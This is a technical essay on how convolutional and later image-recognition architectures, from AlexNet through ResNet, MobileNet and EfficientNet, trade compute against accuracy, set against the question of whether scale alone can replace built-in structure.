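Brooks and Sutton disagree less about electricity use than they once did. Brooks objected that a self-driving car's computers need about 2,500 watts, while a human brain needs 20. Constantin (2026) reports in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* that Sutton's new company, Oak Lab, aims to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts.

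### What convolution saves

AlexNet's first layer shows the size of the saving. Its input is 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers and its output is 55 × 55 × 96 = 290,400 numbers. There are three ways to connect them:

| Connections | Weights | Multiply-and-add steps per image |
|---|---|---|
| Every output to every input | 43.7 billion | 43.7 billion |
| Each output to an 11 × 11 patch, with separate weights at every position | 105 million | 105 million |
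| Each output to an 11 × 11 patch, with shared filters | 34,848 | 105 million |

Locality reduces both the number of weights and the amount of arithmetic about 415-fold. Sharing the weights across all 3,025 positions then divides their number by 3,025, but it saves no arithmetic because the layer still applies each filter at every position. A fully connected version of this layer would take nearly 60 times as much arithmetic as all of AlexNet. Its weights, at four bytes each, would fill 175 gigabytes of memory, while Krizhevsky's two graphics cards had 6 gigabytes in total.

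The difference in the number of weights grows with image size. A single k × k filter has k² weights regardless of the size of the image. For an n × n image, *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) puts the equivalent fully connected layer at n²(n − k + 1)² weights, so doubling the image's width and height multiplies that total by about 16.

People who train fully connected networks shrink the images and use far fewer units, rather than building a layer with 44 billion weights to replace one with 35,000. As a result, the missing structure mainly lowers accuracy.

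A fully connected layer can do everything a convolutional layer can if most of its weights are zero and the rest repeat in the right pattern, but training may not find that pattern. In *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) got fully connected networks to develop it from inputs with a suitable local structure, but they say that earlier attempts to learn it from ordinary classification tasks had failed without specially designed training penalties.

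### Learning locality from scratch

Neyshabur designed such a penalty. He began with a small network of one convolutional layer followed by two fully connected ones, and removed its convolutional structure in two stages. The first variant kept the local connections but had separate weights at every position, and the second was fully connected. He trained the networks on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training pictures, each 32 pixels square, in ten classes.

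| Network | Weights | Accuracy after 400 epochs | Accuracy after 4,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 138 million | 84.1% | 87.1% |
| Local, without sharing | 147 million | 81.5% | 85.9% |
| Fully connected | 256 million | 72.8% | 78.6% |
| Fully connected, with Neyshabur's penalty | 256 million at the start | – | 85.2% |

After the longer training, removing shared weights lowered accuracy by 1.2 points, and removing locality lowered it by another 7.2. Neyshabur found that locality also mattered more than shared weights in a deeper network, where the drops were 3.7 and 22.5 points.

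His method, β-LASSO, adds two operations to ordinary training. If w is a weight, g is the slope of the error with respect to it and η is the step size, each update is

w ← w − η(g + λ × sign(w)), then w ← 0 if |w| < βλ

The λ term pulls every weight towards zero, so a weight stays large only if training on the pictures keeps pushing it away from zero. The second operation deletes weights that have become too small. Neither operation uses information about which pixels are neighbours. Yet most of the surviving first-layer weights formed small local clusters, and the layer had fewer non-zero weights than the local network. The accuracy gap to the matching convolutional network shrank from 8.4 points to 1.9.

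This is good evidence that training can discover locality, at least in tiny pictures, but the training took a lot of computation. By the formula for training compute, 4,000 epochs with 256 million weights take about 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, nearly two-thirds of what AlexNet needed for full-sized photographs. Neyshabur's deeper convolutional network had only 1.45 million weights and reached 88.8% accuracy in 400 epochs. He also judged the fully connected network to be as accurate as the best convolutional networks of 2013.

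β-LASSO doesn't encourage weight sharing. *Weight-Sharing Regularization* (2023) describes a follow-up on CIFAR-10 with a penalty that does, and the fully connected network then learned local filters that repeated at different positions across the image.

Mori and Weber (2026), in *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks*, calculated how much training weight sharing saves in an idealised case. A fixed convolutional network labels random inputs, and two other networks learn to reproduce its labels. One shares its filters across P positions, and the other has a separate filter for each position. If the inputs at different positions are unrelated, the second network follows exactly the same learning curve as the first but needs P times as many steps, each using a new example. AlexNet's last three convolutional layers work on a 13 × 13 grid, so a crude reading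 of this result suggests that removing sharing there would require 169 times as many training examples.

Weight sharing should help less than that on real photographs, because different parts of a photograph resemble one another, and Mori and Weber show that such correlations can reduce the advantage of sharing. When they tuned the learning rate to the length of training, the network without sharing did better in short runs and the convolutional network did better in long ones. In Neyshabur's small networks, the benefit of sharing instead shrank as training went on, so the theory is not yet a reliable guide to real images.

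### Patches in place of convolutions

In *MLP-Mixer*, Tolstikhin, Houlsby and colleagues (2021) tested a much larger network without conventional convolutional layers. MLP stands for multi-layer perceptron, another name for a fully connected network. Mixer cuts an image 224 pixels square into 196 patches, each 16 pixels square, and turns each patch into a list of several hundred numbers, called features. These lists form a table with one row per patch and one column per feature.

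Each layer of Mixer then processes the table in two steps. First, a small fully connected network combines the values in each column, which hold a single feature from all over the image. This lets distant parts of the image interact from the first layer onwards, which is impossible with small filters. A second small network then combines the values in each row, which hold the features of a single patch. Each network uses the same weights for every column or row it processes.

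Mixer still has a good deal of built-in structure. Its patches keep neighbouring pixels together, and it applies the same weights to every patch. Tolstikhin and colleagues acknowledge that it is in a sense "a very special CNN", or convolutional network. They also trained it on images with the pixels scrambled in the same way in each one. Reordering the patches, and the pixels within each patch, made no difference to Mixer. Scrambling pixels across the whole image reduced its accuracy by about 45%, compared with about 75% for a ResNet.

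The team pre-trained Mixers on image datasets of three sizes and tested them on ImageNet. They measured compute in core-days on Google's TPU v3 chips and reported top-1 accuracy.

| Pre-training images | Mixer | Cost | Strong convolutional network | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million | 76.4% | 10 | 86.5% | – |
| 14 million | 84.2% | 410 | 85.4% | 940 |
| 300 million | 87.9% | 1,010 | 89.2% | 1,860 |

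The gap falls from ten points to a little over one. The networks in the table differ in size and training recipe, but a closer comparison favours Mixer. With 300 million pre-training images and the same image resolution at test time, the largest Mixer scored 86.3% after 1,010 core-days, while a large ResNet scored 84.7% after 1,780. At that scale, giving up convolution required no extra computing time.

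Replacing built-in knowledge of images took a lot of pictures. In another experiment, Tolstikhin and colleagues kept the amount of computation fixed and varied the number of different images from 3% of the 300 million to all of them, training for more epochs on the smaller sets. On the smallest set, the Mixers overfitted badly, and the convolutional network overfitted less. As the set grew, the convolutional network levelled off while a large Mixer kept improving. Since each network used the same compute in every run, the improvement must have come from the extra images.

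Researchers have since removed the patches too. *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* (2024) describes vision transformers that treat every pixel separately and outperform versions with built-in locality. But using pixels instead of 16-by-16 patches gives the model 256 times as many inputs, and the computation needed to compare every pair grows with the square of the number of inputs. According to *Pixel-Level Transformers in Remote Sensing* (2026), these computing demands limited the early work to small-scale datasets.

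### Networks with no image structure

In *Scaling MLPs*, Bachmann, Anagnostidis and Hofmann (2023) went back to the plain fully connected network. They shrank each picture to 64 × 64 pixels and fed it in as a list of 12,288 numbers, so the network had no information about which pixels were neighbours. Each block in their main design expands from 1,024 units to 4,096 and back, and connections let signals skip the block. The largest version has 124 million weights.

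| Network and training | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 100 epochs, unaltered pictures | 58.1% | 8.7% |
| Fully connected, 5,000 epochs, altered pictures | 75.4% | 31.7% |
| Larger version, pre-trained on 12 million altered pictures | 94.2% | 43.3% |
| The same, averaging over 100 crops of each test picture | 95.5% | 51.5% |
| ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, no pre-training | 93.2% | 69.7% |

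On CIFAR-10, the pre-trained network beat ResNet-18, and Bachmann and colleagues conclude that enough scale can make up for the lack of built-in knowledge of images. The comparison favors their network, because ResNet-18 had no pre-training. On ImageNet, their network was 18 points behind the ResNet even with pre-training, although the ResNet had the advantage of full-sized pictures.

AlexNet is a more useful comparison. Pre-training the fully connected network for 800 epochs took about 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP by the usual formula, about 15 times AlexNet's training compute, and used about ten times as many distinct images. Yet its top-1 accuracy was 51.5%, compared with around 63% for AlexNet. Part of the gap must come from the smaller images. But averaging over random crops added about eight points, which Bachmann and colleagues take as a sign that the network struggles to locate off-centre objects,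 the problem Brooks said convolution was meant to solve.

The results also depended on altering the training pictures. The program cropped and mirrored them at random, as in AlexNet's training, and blended pairs together. Without these changes, a network pre-trained on 12 million pictures scored 69.9% on CIFAR-10, while a network trained with them on CIFAR-10's own 50,000 pictures scored 75.4%. The changes also made the first-layer weights more local; without them, the weights had almost no structure. Brooks's complaint that human effort has merely moved elsewhere is fair here, because a programmer who adds random cropping is supplying the knowledge that a shifted object keeps its label, which is much the same knowledge that convolution builds in.

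### The price of doing without convolution

Bachmann and colleagues also found that their networks' error fell roughly as compute to the power −α, with α between 0.12 and 0.35 depending on the test. If the ImageNet result followed such a curve, cutting the error from 48.5% to AlexNet's 37% would take between two and ten times as much compute, or roughly 30 to 150 times what AlexNet used. This extrapolation is rough, and it fails if the curve flattens before reaching 37%.

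Most of the additional compute would have to go into training the fully connected network on more images. Bachmann and colleagues found that, for the best results, the number of images should grow as compute to the power 0.65 and the number of weights as compute to the power 0.35. With 100 times the compute, that means about 20 times as many images and five times as many weights. For transformers, the two should grow about equally, a difference they attribute to the fully connected network's lack of built-in structure.

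On these figures, Brooks's "many orders of magnitude" looks too high for matching AlexNet, and about two orders seems more likely. Matching later convolutional networks would take more computing power, and nobody in these experiments managed it on ImageNet without some structure suited to images. Sutton is right that good networks now need less of this structure. Mixer needs less structure than a ResNet and takes no more computing power to train, but only with 300 million labelled pictures from a collection that Google keeps private. In 2012 all of ImageNet had about 15 million, so a team that gave up convolution would have run short of pictures even with unlimited computing power.

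## How the later architectures work

The researchers who improved on AlexNet kept its convolutions but changed nearly everything else, including the filter sizes, the number of layers and how the layers were connected. Some of the new networks needed far more arithmetic than AlexNet, and others far less. *ShuffleNet* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) and *EfficientNet* (Tan and Le, 2019) give comparable figures for many of them. The errors below are for one central crop of each test picture. Averaging over several crops, as contest entrants did, would lower them.

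| Network | Year | Multiply-and-add steps per picture | Top-1 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 0.72 billion | 42.8% |
| VGG-16 | 2014 | 15.3 billion | 28.5% |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 1.5 billion | 31.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 2015 | 4.1 billion | 24.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 2015 | 11 billion | 22.2% |
| MobileNet | 2017 | 0.57 billion | 29.4% |
| ShuffleNet | 2017 | 0.14 billion | 32.4% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 2019 | 0.39 billion | 22.9% |

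EfficientNet-B0 makes just over half as many mistakes as AlexNet, with just over half the arithmetic. The table can't show how much of this improvement comes from architecture, because the teams also used different training recipes. Experiments in which a team changed only one part of a network are more informative.

### Deep stacks of small filters

Karen Simonyan and Andrew Zisserman of the University of Oxford built the VGG networks to measure the effect of depth. Nearly all of the networks' filters cover 3 × 3 pixels, compared with 11 × 11 for AlexNet's first filters. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* describes 3 × 3 as the smallest size that can capture left and right, up and down, and centre.

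Small filters can still respond to large patterns if they come in stacks. A filter in the second layer combines a 3 × 3 block of first-layer outputs. Each of those outputs depends on a 3 × 3 block of pixels, and the blocks overlap, so the second-layer output depends on 5 × 5 pixels. A third layer extends this to 7 × 7. The grid of outputs from one filter is called a channel. If every layer has C channels, the alternatives compare like this:

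three 3 × 3 layers: 3 × 3² × C² = 27C² weights

one 7 × 7 layer: 7² × C² = 49C² weights

The single layer needs 81% more weights and 81% more arithmetic, because the network applies each weight once at every position. The stack also applies the rectified unit three times instead of once, so it can represent more complicated patterns.

To test this, Simonyan and Zisserman replaced each pair of 3 × 3 layers in a 13-layer network with a single 5 × 5 layer. The shallower network's top-1 error was 7 points higher. If its layers kept their widths, it needed about a sixth less arithmetic. That reduction seems too small to explain the difference, since cutting AlexNet's arithmetic almost in half had raised its error by only 1.7 points.

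The 16-layer version of VGG needs 21 times as much arithmetic per picture as AlexNet, and training one VGG network took two to three weeks on four GPUs. Poor starting weights can stall a deep network's training, so Simonyan and Zisserman first trained an 11-layer network and copied seven of its layers into the deeper ones. They later learned that a better way to choose random starting weights made this unnecessary. The error fell as they went from 11 layers to 19, where it levelled off.

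VGG fits the brute-force account best of all the designs between 2014 and 2019, since it used familiar parts in much greater numbers. But one of AlexNet's parts, a normalisation step that had cut its top-1 error by 1.4 points, did not improve an 11-layer VGG network.

### GoogLeNet and its claim about new ideas

VGG came second in the 2014 contest, behind Google's GoogLeNet. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *Going deeper with convolutions*, wanted a larger network without the usual increase in computation. Doubling the number of filters in two consecutive convolutional layers quadruples the arithmetic in the second. For most of their experiments, they limited computation to 1.5 billion multiply-and-add steps per picture, a tenth of what VGG-16 needs.

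Most of GoogLeNet's 22 layers belong to units called Inception modules. Each module applies 1 × 1, 3 × 3 and 5 × 5 filters and a pooling step to the same input in parallel, then joins the resulting channels. The next module can then use patterns of several sizes at once.

The 5 × 5 filters are costly when the input has many channels, and the 1 × 1 filters solve this problem. A 1 × 1 filter ignores neighbouring positions and only combines the channels at a single one, so a layer of such filters can squeeze many channels into a few before the larger filters do their work. In the first module, the input has 192 channels and the 5 × 5 filters produce 32. The number of multiplications per position is

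without squeezing: 5 × 5 × 192 × 32 = 153,600

squeezing to 16 channels first: 192 × 16 + 5 × 5 × 16 × 32 = 15,872

This is nearly a tenfold saving, at the risk of losing information in the squeeze.

GoogLeNet also has a twelfth as many weights as AlexNet, but it does about twice as much arithmetic per picture. Most of AlexNet's extra weights are in its fully connected layers, which do little of its arithmetic and which GoogLeNet largely replaces with an average over each channel. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that GoogLeNet reached AlexNet's accuracy in an eleventh as many epochs, so it needed less computation in total to train to that accuracy.

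Szegedy and colleagues write that most recent progress was "mainly a consequence of new ideas, algorithms and improved network architectures", and not just of hardware, data and bigger models. A 2016 blog post, *The role of novel ideas in neural network research & applications*, quotes this sentence to argue against the view that GoogLeNet won by brute force. It adds that the network was designed so that it could run on small devices. Training needs were also modest, since Google used ordinary processors and Szegedy and colleagues estimated that a few high-end GPUs could train the network within a week, not much more than AlexNet had needed.

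In the paper, however, the sentence is an opening remark, not a finding. The paper supports it by noting that the leading 2014 entries used no new sources of data and that GoogLeNet had fewer weights than AlexNet. Neither fact is much evidence about compute. The team did not train an enlarged AlexNet for comparison, and they write in their conclusion that they expect networks of similar depth and width that use much more computation to do about as well. VGG supports this expectation, since Simonyan and Zisserman report that a single VGG network was more accurate than a single GoogLeNet.

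The paper's results are better evidence than its introduction. A single GoogLeNet, averaged over ten crops, had a top-5 error of 9.15%, about half of AlexNet's 18.2%. It used about twice as much arithmetic as AlexNet, but a similar increase had lowered AlexNet's error by only 1.2 points. Some of the improvement must therefore come from the design or the training recipe. The exact recipe is hard to determine because the team kept changing how it sampled the training images in the months before the contest.

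GoogLeNet's winning error rate of 6.67% also depended on a lot of computation at test time. The team averaged the predictions of seven networks over 144 crops of each picture, which took 1,008 forward passes. With one network and one crop, the error rate was 10.07%.

The blog post goes too far in calling the ideas behind GoogLeNet "well backed up in theory". The design started from a theorem about building sparse networks, but Szegedy and colleagues note that the proof requires very strong conditions. They also question whether their guiding principles are the reason the network works.

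### Batch normalization

Each layer of a network has to adapt to inputs that keep changing while the earlier layers learn, which slows training down. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, addressed this by rescaling values inside the network. Training programs process pictures in small groups called mini-batches and adjust the weights once per group. For one channel, let μ be the mean of its values across the mini-batch and σ² their variance. Batch normalization turns each value x into

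x̂ = (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε), and then y = γx̂ + β

The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. If the values are 2, 4, 6 and 8, their mean and variance are both 5, and the normalized values are about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The network learns γ and β along with its weights, so it can restore the original scale where that works better. After training, fixed averages replace μ and σ², so the output for one picture no longer depends on the others in its group.

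Batch normalization mainly helps by letting training take bigger steps. Suppose an adjustment doubles all the weights in a layer. The layer's raw outputs double, along with their mean and spread, so the normalized values stay the same. The slope of the error with respect to the larger weights is also half as steep, which keeps them from growing further. Ioffe and Szegedy could therefore raise the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, by a factor of 5 or even 30. When they tried a factor of 5 without batch normalization, the weights grew too large for the computer to represent.

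They tested the method on Inception, a variant of GoogLeNet:

| Version | Steps to reach 72.2% top-1 accuracy | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original Inception | 31.0 million | 72.2% |
| With batch normalization | 13.3 million | 72.7% |
| With a 5 times higher learning rate and other changes as well | 2.1 million | 73.0% |
| The same, but with a 30 times higher learning rate | 2.7 million | 74.8% |

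Ioffe and Szegedy's headline result is a 14-fold reduction in the network's training steps, from 31.0 million to 2.1 million. Batch normalization alone accounts for a factor of 2.3. The rest came with changes to the training recipe, including removing dropout, shuffling the pictures more thoroughly, distorting them less, and raising the learning rate. The original network could not train at the higher rate, so the gain cannot be cleanly divided between architecture and recipe.

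The original network also trained slowly. At 32 pictures per step, its 31 million steps amount to roughly 770 epochs, whereas VGG trained for 74. A better-tuned original might have left less room for improvement.

Batch normalization also allowed Inception to train without ReLUs, the units AlexNet had used in place of tanh. With sigmoid units, which flatten out at both ends much as tanh units do, Inception never did better than guessing. Adding batch normalization raised its accuracy to 69.8%.

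### The experiment on depth

By 2015, the obvious way to scale up was to add layers. VGG's gains had levelled off at 19 layers, but better starting weights and batch normalization had made it possible to train much deeper networks. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) asked whether stacking more layers was enough to produce better networks.

"Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition" describes two plain networks in the style of VGG, with batch normalization after every convolution. One had 18 layers and needed 1.8 billion multiply-and-add steps per picture, and the other had 34 layers and needed 3.6 billion. Both trained from scratch on the ImageNet contest's training pictures.

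The deeper, 34-layer network did worse, with a top-1 error of 28.54% compared with 27.94% for the shallower one. Overfitting can't be the reason, because the deeper network also had a higher error on its training images throughout training.

This is strange, because a 34-layer network that does at least as well is easy to construct. If you add 16 layers to the trained 18-layer network, and each passes its input along unchanged, the new network gives exactly the same answers. So the 34-layer network could represent a solution as good as the 18-layer network's, but training failed to find it.

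He and colleagues changed what the layers had to learn. In their residual networks, or ResNets, a shortcut carries the input x around each pair of layers and adds it to what the pair computes, F(x):

y = x + F(x)

Suppose the input is (3, 1) and the ideal output is (3.2, 0.9). A plain pair of layers has to produce the whole output, while a residual pair only has to produce the difference, (0.2, −0.1). If the ideal output is the same as the input, the residual pair's weights can shrink towards zero. Plain layers would have to learn to copy their input exactly, which seems to be hard.

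The shortcuts in this experiment had no weights, and their only cost was the addition. The plain and residual networks could therefore have the same depth, width and number of weights, and practically the same amount of arithmetic. These are the top-1 errors, averaging over ten crops:

| Depth | Plain | With shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| 18 layers | 27.94% | 27.88% |
| 34 layers | 28.54% | 25.03% |

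With shortcuts, the deeper network was better by nearly 3 points instead of worse by 0.6. Its training error was also considerably lower.

I know of no clearer evidence against the view that the existing design only needed more compute.

Doubling the arithmetic by adding layers made the plain network worse. Training for three times as many steps, the other easy way to use more compute, did not fix this. An addition that required almost no extra computation cut the error by 3.5 points.

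The same thing happened on the small images in CIFAR-10. Training error rose as plain networks grew from 20 layers to 56, and a plain network with 110 layers got more than 60% wrong, while a 110-layer ResNet had a test error of 6.43%.

The experiment tested only depth and length of training, though the team could have spent the extra arithmetic on wider layers or larger pictures instead. The shortcuts also made almost no difference at 18 layers, and they would probably have done nothing for AlexNet, which had only eight. They became valuable once researchers had the hardware and methods to train networks deep enough to need them.

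Even with shortcuts, adding layers eventually stopped helping. A ResNet with 1,202 layers had a training error below 0.1% on CIFAR-10, but its test error was 7.93%, higher than the 110-layer version's. Kaiming He and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, since 19 million weights may be too many for 50,000 small training images.

### Why shortcuts help

A year later, He, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, worked out how shortcuts affect backpropagation. Let xₗ be the input to block number l. Every block adds something to its input, so the input to a later block L is the earlier input plus everything added in between:

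x_L = xₗ + F(xₗ) + … + F(x_L₋₁)

Let E be the error and S the sum of all the F terms. By the chain rule,

∂E/∂xₗ = ∂E/∂x_L × (1 + ∂S/∂xₗ)

The 1 comes from the shortcuts, which also let the error signal at block L reach block l directly, whatever the weights in between. In a plain network, the signal has to pass through every layer, and each layer multiplies it by some factor. If every factor were 0.9, only about 0.5% of the signal would be left after 50 layers.

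The team tested the explanation by altering the shortcuts in a 110-layer ResNet, which had a 6.61% error on CIFAR-10 when unaltered. The network has 54 blocks, so halving the signal on every shortcut leaves 0.5⁵⁴ of it on the direct route, or practically nothing, and the error rose above 20%. Putting a learned 1 × 1 convolution on each shortcut gave an error of 12.22%, even though the convolution adds weights and could learn to copy its input. Training error also rose, which again suggests that the network was harder to train, not that it lacked capacity.

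The reason the plain networks failed is less certain. Bourceanu, De La Fuente and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations and Models in Modern Computer Vision*, credit ResNets with solving the vanishing gradient problem, in which the error signal fades before it reaches the early layers. In 2015, the inventors of ResNets doubted that this problem had caused the failure, because they had checked the signals in their plain networks and found that batch normalization kept them from fading. They guessed that deep plain networks learn exponentially slowly, and left the reason to future work.

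*Identity Connections in Residual Nets Improve Noise Stability* (2019) reproduces the failure in simplified networks. Going from 32 layers to 44 multiplied the training loss by about 3.5 in plain networks and 1.5 in residual ones. Some of that gap may come from the learning rate, which had to be ten times lower for the 44-layer plain network than for the others.

Adding a signal to its own earlier value predates ResNet. Bourceanu and colleagues trace it to LSTMs, networks for sequential data that date from 1997, and to the highway networks of 2015, which used learned gates to control how much of the input each shortcut carried. ResNet removed the gates. In the 2016 tests, gated shortcuts did worse than plain ones, and came close only when the gates started almost fully open.

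### More layers than VGG, with less arithmetic

For still deeper networks, He and colleagues used a three-layer block that needs less computation. A 1 × 1 convolution reduces 256 channels to 64, a 3 × 3 convolution processes those 64, and another 1 × 1 convolution restores the 256. This takes 69,632 multiplications per position, while two ordinary 3 × 3 layers with 256 channels would take about 1.2 million. GoogLeNet also used 1 × 1 convolutions to reduce the number of channels.

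| Network | Multiply-and-add steps per picture | Top-1 error, ten crops |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 15.3 billion | 28.07% |
| Plain, 34 layers | 3.6 billion | 28.54% |
| ResNet-50 | 3.8 billion | 22.85% |
| ResNet-101 | 7.6 billion | 21.75% |
| ResNet-152 | 11.3 billion | 21.43% |

ResNet-152 has eight times as many layers as VGG-19 but needs only 11.3 billion steps per picture, against 19.6 billion. Even compared with VGG-16, it uses about a quarter less arithmetic and makes nearly a quarter fewer mistakes. It needs less arithmetic partly because its first convolution and a pooling step reduce the grid from 224 × 224 positions to 56 × 56, whereas VGG applies its first two layers at full size.

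Shortcuts explain only part of ResNet's advantage over VGG. The plain 34-layer network nearly matched VGG-16 with less than a quarter of the arithmetic, so the leaner layout and batch normalization must have helped a good deal. Within the ResNet family, extra compute had diminishing returns. Going from 50 layers to 152 tripled the arithmetic but reduced error by only 1.4 percentage points.

A combination of six ResNets won the 2015 contest with a top-5 error of 3.57%, below the better human annotator's 5.1%.

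### Cheaper convolutions for phones

Phones can't perform billions of operations for every picture without delay, so designers looked for ways to reduce the computation in each convolution. An ordinary convolution does two jobs at once, finding patterns within each channel and combining the channels. In *MobileNets*, Howard, Zhu and colleagues (2017) built a network around depthwise separable convolution, an existing technique that splits these jobs between two layers. The first applies one small filter to each channel separately, and the second combines the results with 1 × 1 filters.

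Take a 3 × 3 convolution with 128 input channels and 128 output channels. At each position, the number of multiplications is

ordinary: 3 × 3 × 128 × 128 = 147,456

separable: 3 × 3 × 128 + 128 × 128 = 1,152 + 16,384 = 17,536

The separable version needs about 8.4 times fewer multiplications. In general, with D × D filters and N output channels, it needs 1/N + 1/D² times as many multiplications as an ordinary convolution. With 3 × 3 filters, the reduction therefore approaches ninefold as the number of output channels grows.

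The ordinary layer can learn a separate 3 × 3 pattern for each of the 16,384 pairs of input and output channels, while the separable layer learns only 128 patterns. Howard and colleagues built MobileNet both ways. Using separable convolutions reduced the multiply-and-add steps from 4.9 billion to 0.57 billion and accuracy from 71.7% to 70.6%. Most of what the ordinary convolutions computed was evidently of little use for this task. *MobileNetV2* (2018) kept the separable convolutions and combined them with shortcuts.

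Because the 3 × 3 filters now need so little arithmetic, the 1 × 1 convolutions account for 95% of MobileNet's total. Zhang and colleagues reduced that too, in ShuffleNet, by dividing the channels into groups and computing each output channel from only the input channels in its own group. With eight groups, the 16,384 multiplications in the example would fall to 2,048. AlexNet had already used two groups, one for each of its graphics cards.

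However, if several grouped layers follow one another, information never crosses between groups. ShuffleNet reorders the channels between layers so that each group receives channels from every group in the previous layer. The reordering involves no multiplication. With eight groups, reordering the channels reduced the top-1 error from 37.6% to 32.4%.

Zhang and colleagues also ran one of the fairest comparisons of designs from this period. They put different building blocks into the same overall layout, adjusted the number of channels until each network needed about 140 million multiply-and-add steps, and trained them all with the same settings.

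| Building block | Top-1 error |
|---|---|
| VGG style, with batch normalization | 50.7% |
| ResNet | 37.3% |
| Separable convolution | 33.6% |
| ResNeXt (a ResNet with grouped 3 × 3 filters) | 33.3% |
| ShuffleNet | 32.4% |

At equal compute, the choice of block made a difference of 18 points. Blocks that need less arithmetic can have more channels for the same compute, and the networks with more channels generally did better. The gap would probably be smaller with more compute, because 140 million steps, less than a hundredth of what VGG-16 uses, leaves a VGG-style network with very few channels. Grouping, for example, added 4.4 points in networks with 13 million steps but only 1.2 points in those with 140 million.

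Counts of operations also overstate how much faster a network runs on a real device, which spends time moving data as well as multiplying. A small ShuffleNet with about AlexNet's accuracy needs 38 million operations instead of 720 million, or 19 times fewer. On a phone processor, it was only about 12 times faster, taking 15 milliseconds per picture compared with 184 for AlexNet.

### How to spend extra computation

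Tan and Le studied the opposite problem, how to make a network bigger. A designer with more compute can add layers, add channels to each layer, or feed in larger pictures. Researchers had usually done only one of these. When Tan and Le tried each separately on a small network, accuracy rose at first but flattened out soon after reaching 80%. Similarly, a ResNet with 1,000 layers is about as accurate as one with 101.

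The three choices depend on one another. In a larger picture, an object covers more pixels, so the network needs more layers before a single output can depend on the whole object. It also needs more channels to represent the finer detail. Tan and Le therefore enlarge everything together, using a single number φ for the amount of extra compute:

depth × α^φ, width × β^φ, picture size × γ^φ, where α × β² × γ² ≈ 2

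Width and picture size are squared because doubling the width doubles both the inputs and the outputs of each layer, and doubling the picture size doubles both its height and breadth. Either change quadruples the arithmetic, while doubling the depth only doubles it. Under the constraint, raising φ by one roughly doubles the total arithmetic. A search on the small network gave α = 1.2, β = 1.1 and γ = 1.15. With φ = 3, the network has 1.73 times as many layers, 1.33 times as many channels and pictures 1.52 times as wide, and requires about seven times as much arithmetic.

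This rule also improved MobileNets and ResNets, but the starting network matters. Tan and Le used architecture search to find theirs, EfficientNet-B0, which consists mainly of the blocks that *MobileNetV2* introduced. It is slightly more accurate than ResNet-50 and uses about a tenth of the arithmetic. A larger version, B4, uses about as much arithmetic as ResNet-50 and is 83.0% accurate, compared with 76.3%. The largest, B7, reached 84.3%, which equalled the best earlier convolutional network. That network had 8.4 times as many weights, and its designers had to split it across several processors to train it because it was so big.

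Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton had expected to improve AlexNet by waiting for faster GPUs, but researchers still had to decide how to use the extra operations. Adding layers alone would have led to the failure that He and colleagues found, and even with shortcuts, more layers would have brought diminishing returns. Once Tan and Le had a good starting network and a rule for enlarging it, more compute was enough to raise accuracy from 77.1% to 84.3%. Their comparison with ResNets is less certain because they used published scores for the older networks, and some of the lead may come from a newer training recipe.

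## Whether later architectures gave another order of magnitude

The winning error fell about sevenfold between AlexNet and the last classification contest in 2017. Russakovsky and colleagues give the winning errors up to 2014, and *Introduction to Computer Vision* gives the later ones.

| Year | Winner | Top-5 error | Improvement on AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% | – |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | 1.4 times |
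| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% | 2.5 times |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% | 4.6 times |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% | 7.3 times |

Starting from AlexNet's other result, 15.3%, would give a factor of 6.8, but that entry had trained on extra pictures.

SENet mostly added blocks to existing designs. As *Advancements in Image Classification using Convolutional Neural Network* (2019) explains, each block averages every channel over the whole picture and passes the averages through two small fully connected layers. It then uses the results to strengthen some channels and weaken others.

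The winning entries combined several networks, and the gap between single networks is smaller. A single AlexNet, averaging over ten crops of each picture, had a top-5 error of 18.2%. *Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks* (2017) reports 4.47% for one SENet on a single crop, about a quarter as much. On the stricter top-1 measure, the SENet's error was 18.68%, compared with 40.7% for AlexNet five years earlier, a drop of a little more than half.

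Some of the improvement came directly from extra computation. ResNet-152 had a top-5 error of 6.7% on test images 224 pixels across and 5.5% on images about 320 pixels across. The larger images roughly double the arithmetic but require no change to the design. SENet's error fell from 4.47% to 3.79% in the same way.

More teams were also competing. The 2013 contest drew 24 teams, more than the previous three years combined, and the 2014 contest drew 36 teams with 123 entries. The best of 123 entries will usually beat the best of a few dozen, even if the methods are no better on average.

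Comparing networks trained on the same images removes one of these complications. *MAPS* (2026) lists the top-1 accuracy of publicly available networks trained only on the contest's images. AlexNet scores 56.5%, VGG-16 71.6%, ResNet-50 76.1%, and ConvNeXt-Base, a convolutional network from 2022, 84.1%. The error fell from 43.5% to 15.9%, a factor of 2.7. A smaller version, ConvNeXt-Tiny, scores 82.5% with less than half as many weights as AlexNet. The networks still differ in training recipe and compute as well as architecture.

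### The best scores and the mistakes in the labels

A network called CoCa has the highest top-1 accuracy on two public lists, at 91.0%. It reached that score in May 2022, according to OpenCodePapers' *image classification on imagenet*, and was still first when Codesota's *ImageNet-1k, still the deciding test* (2026) was updated in May 2026. AlexNet's error of 43.5% was 4.8 times CoCa's 9.0%. But CoCa has 2.1 billion weights, about 34 times as many as AlexNet, and it learned from captioned pictures before its designers adapted it to ImageNet.

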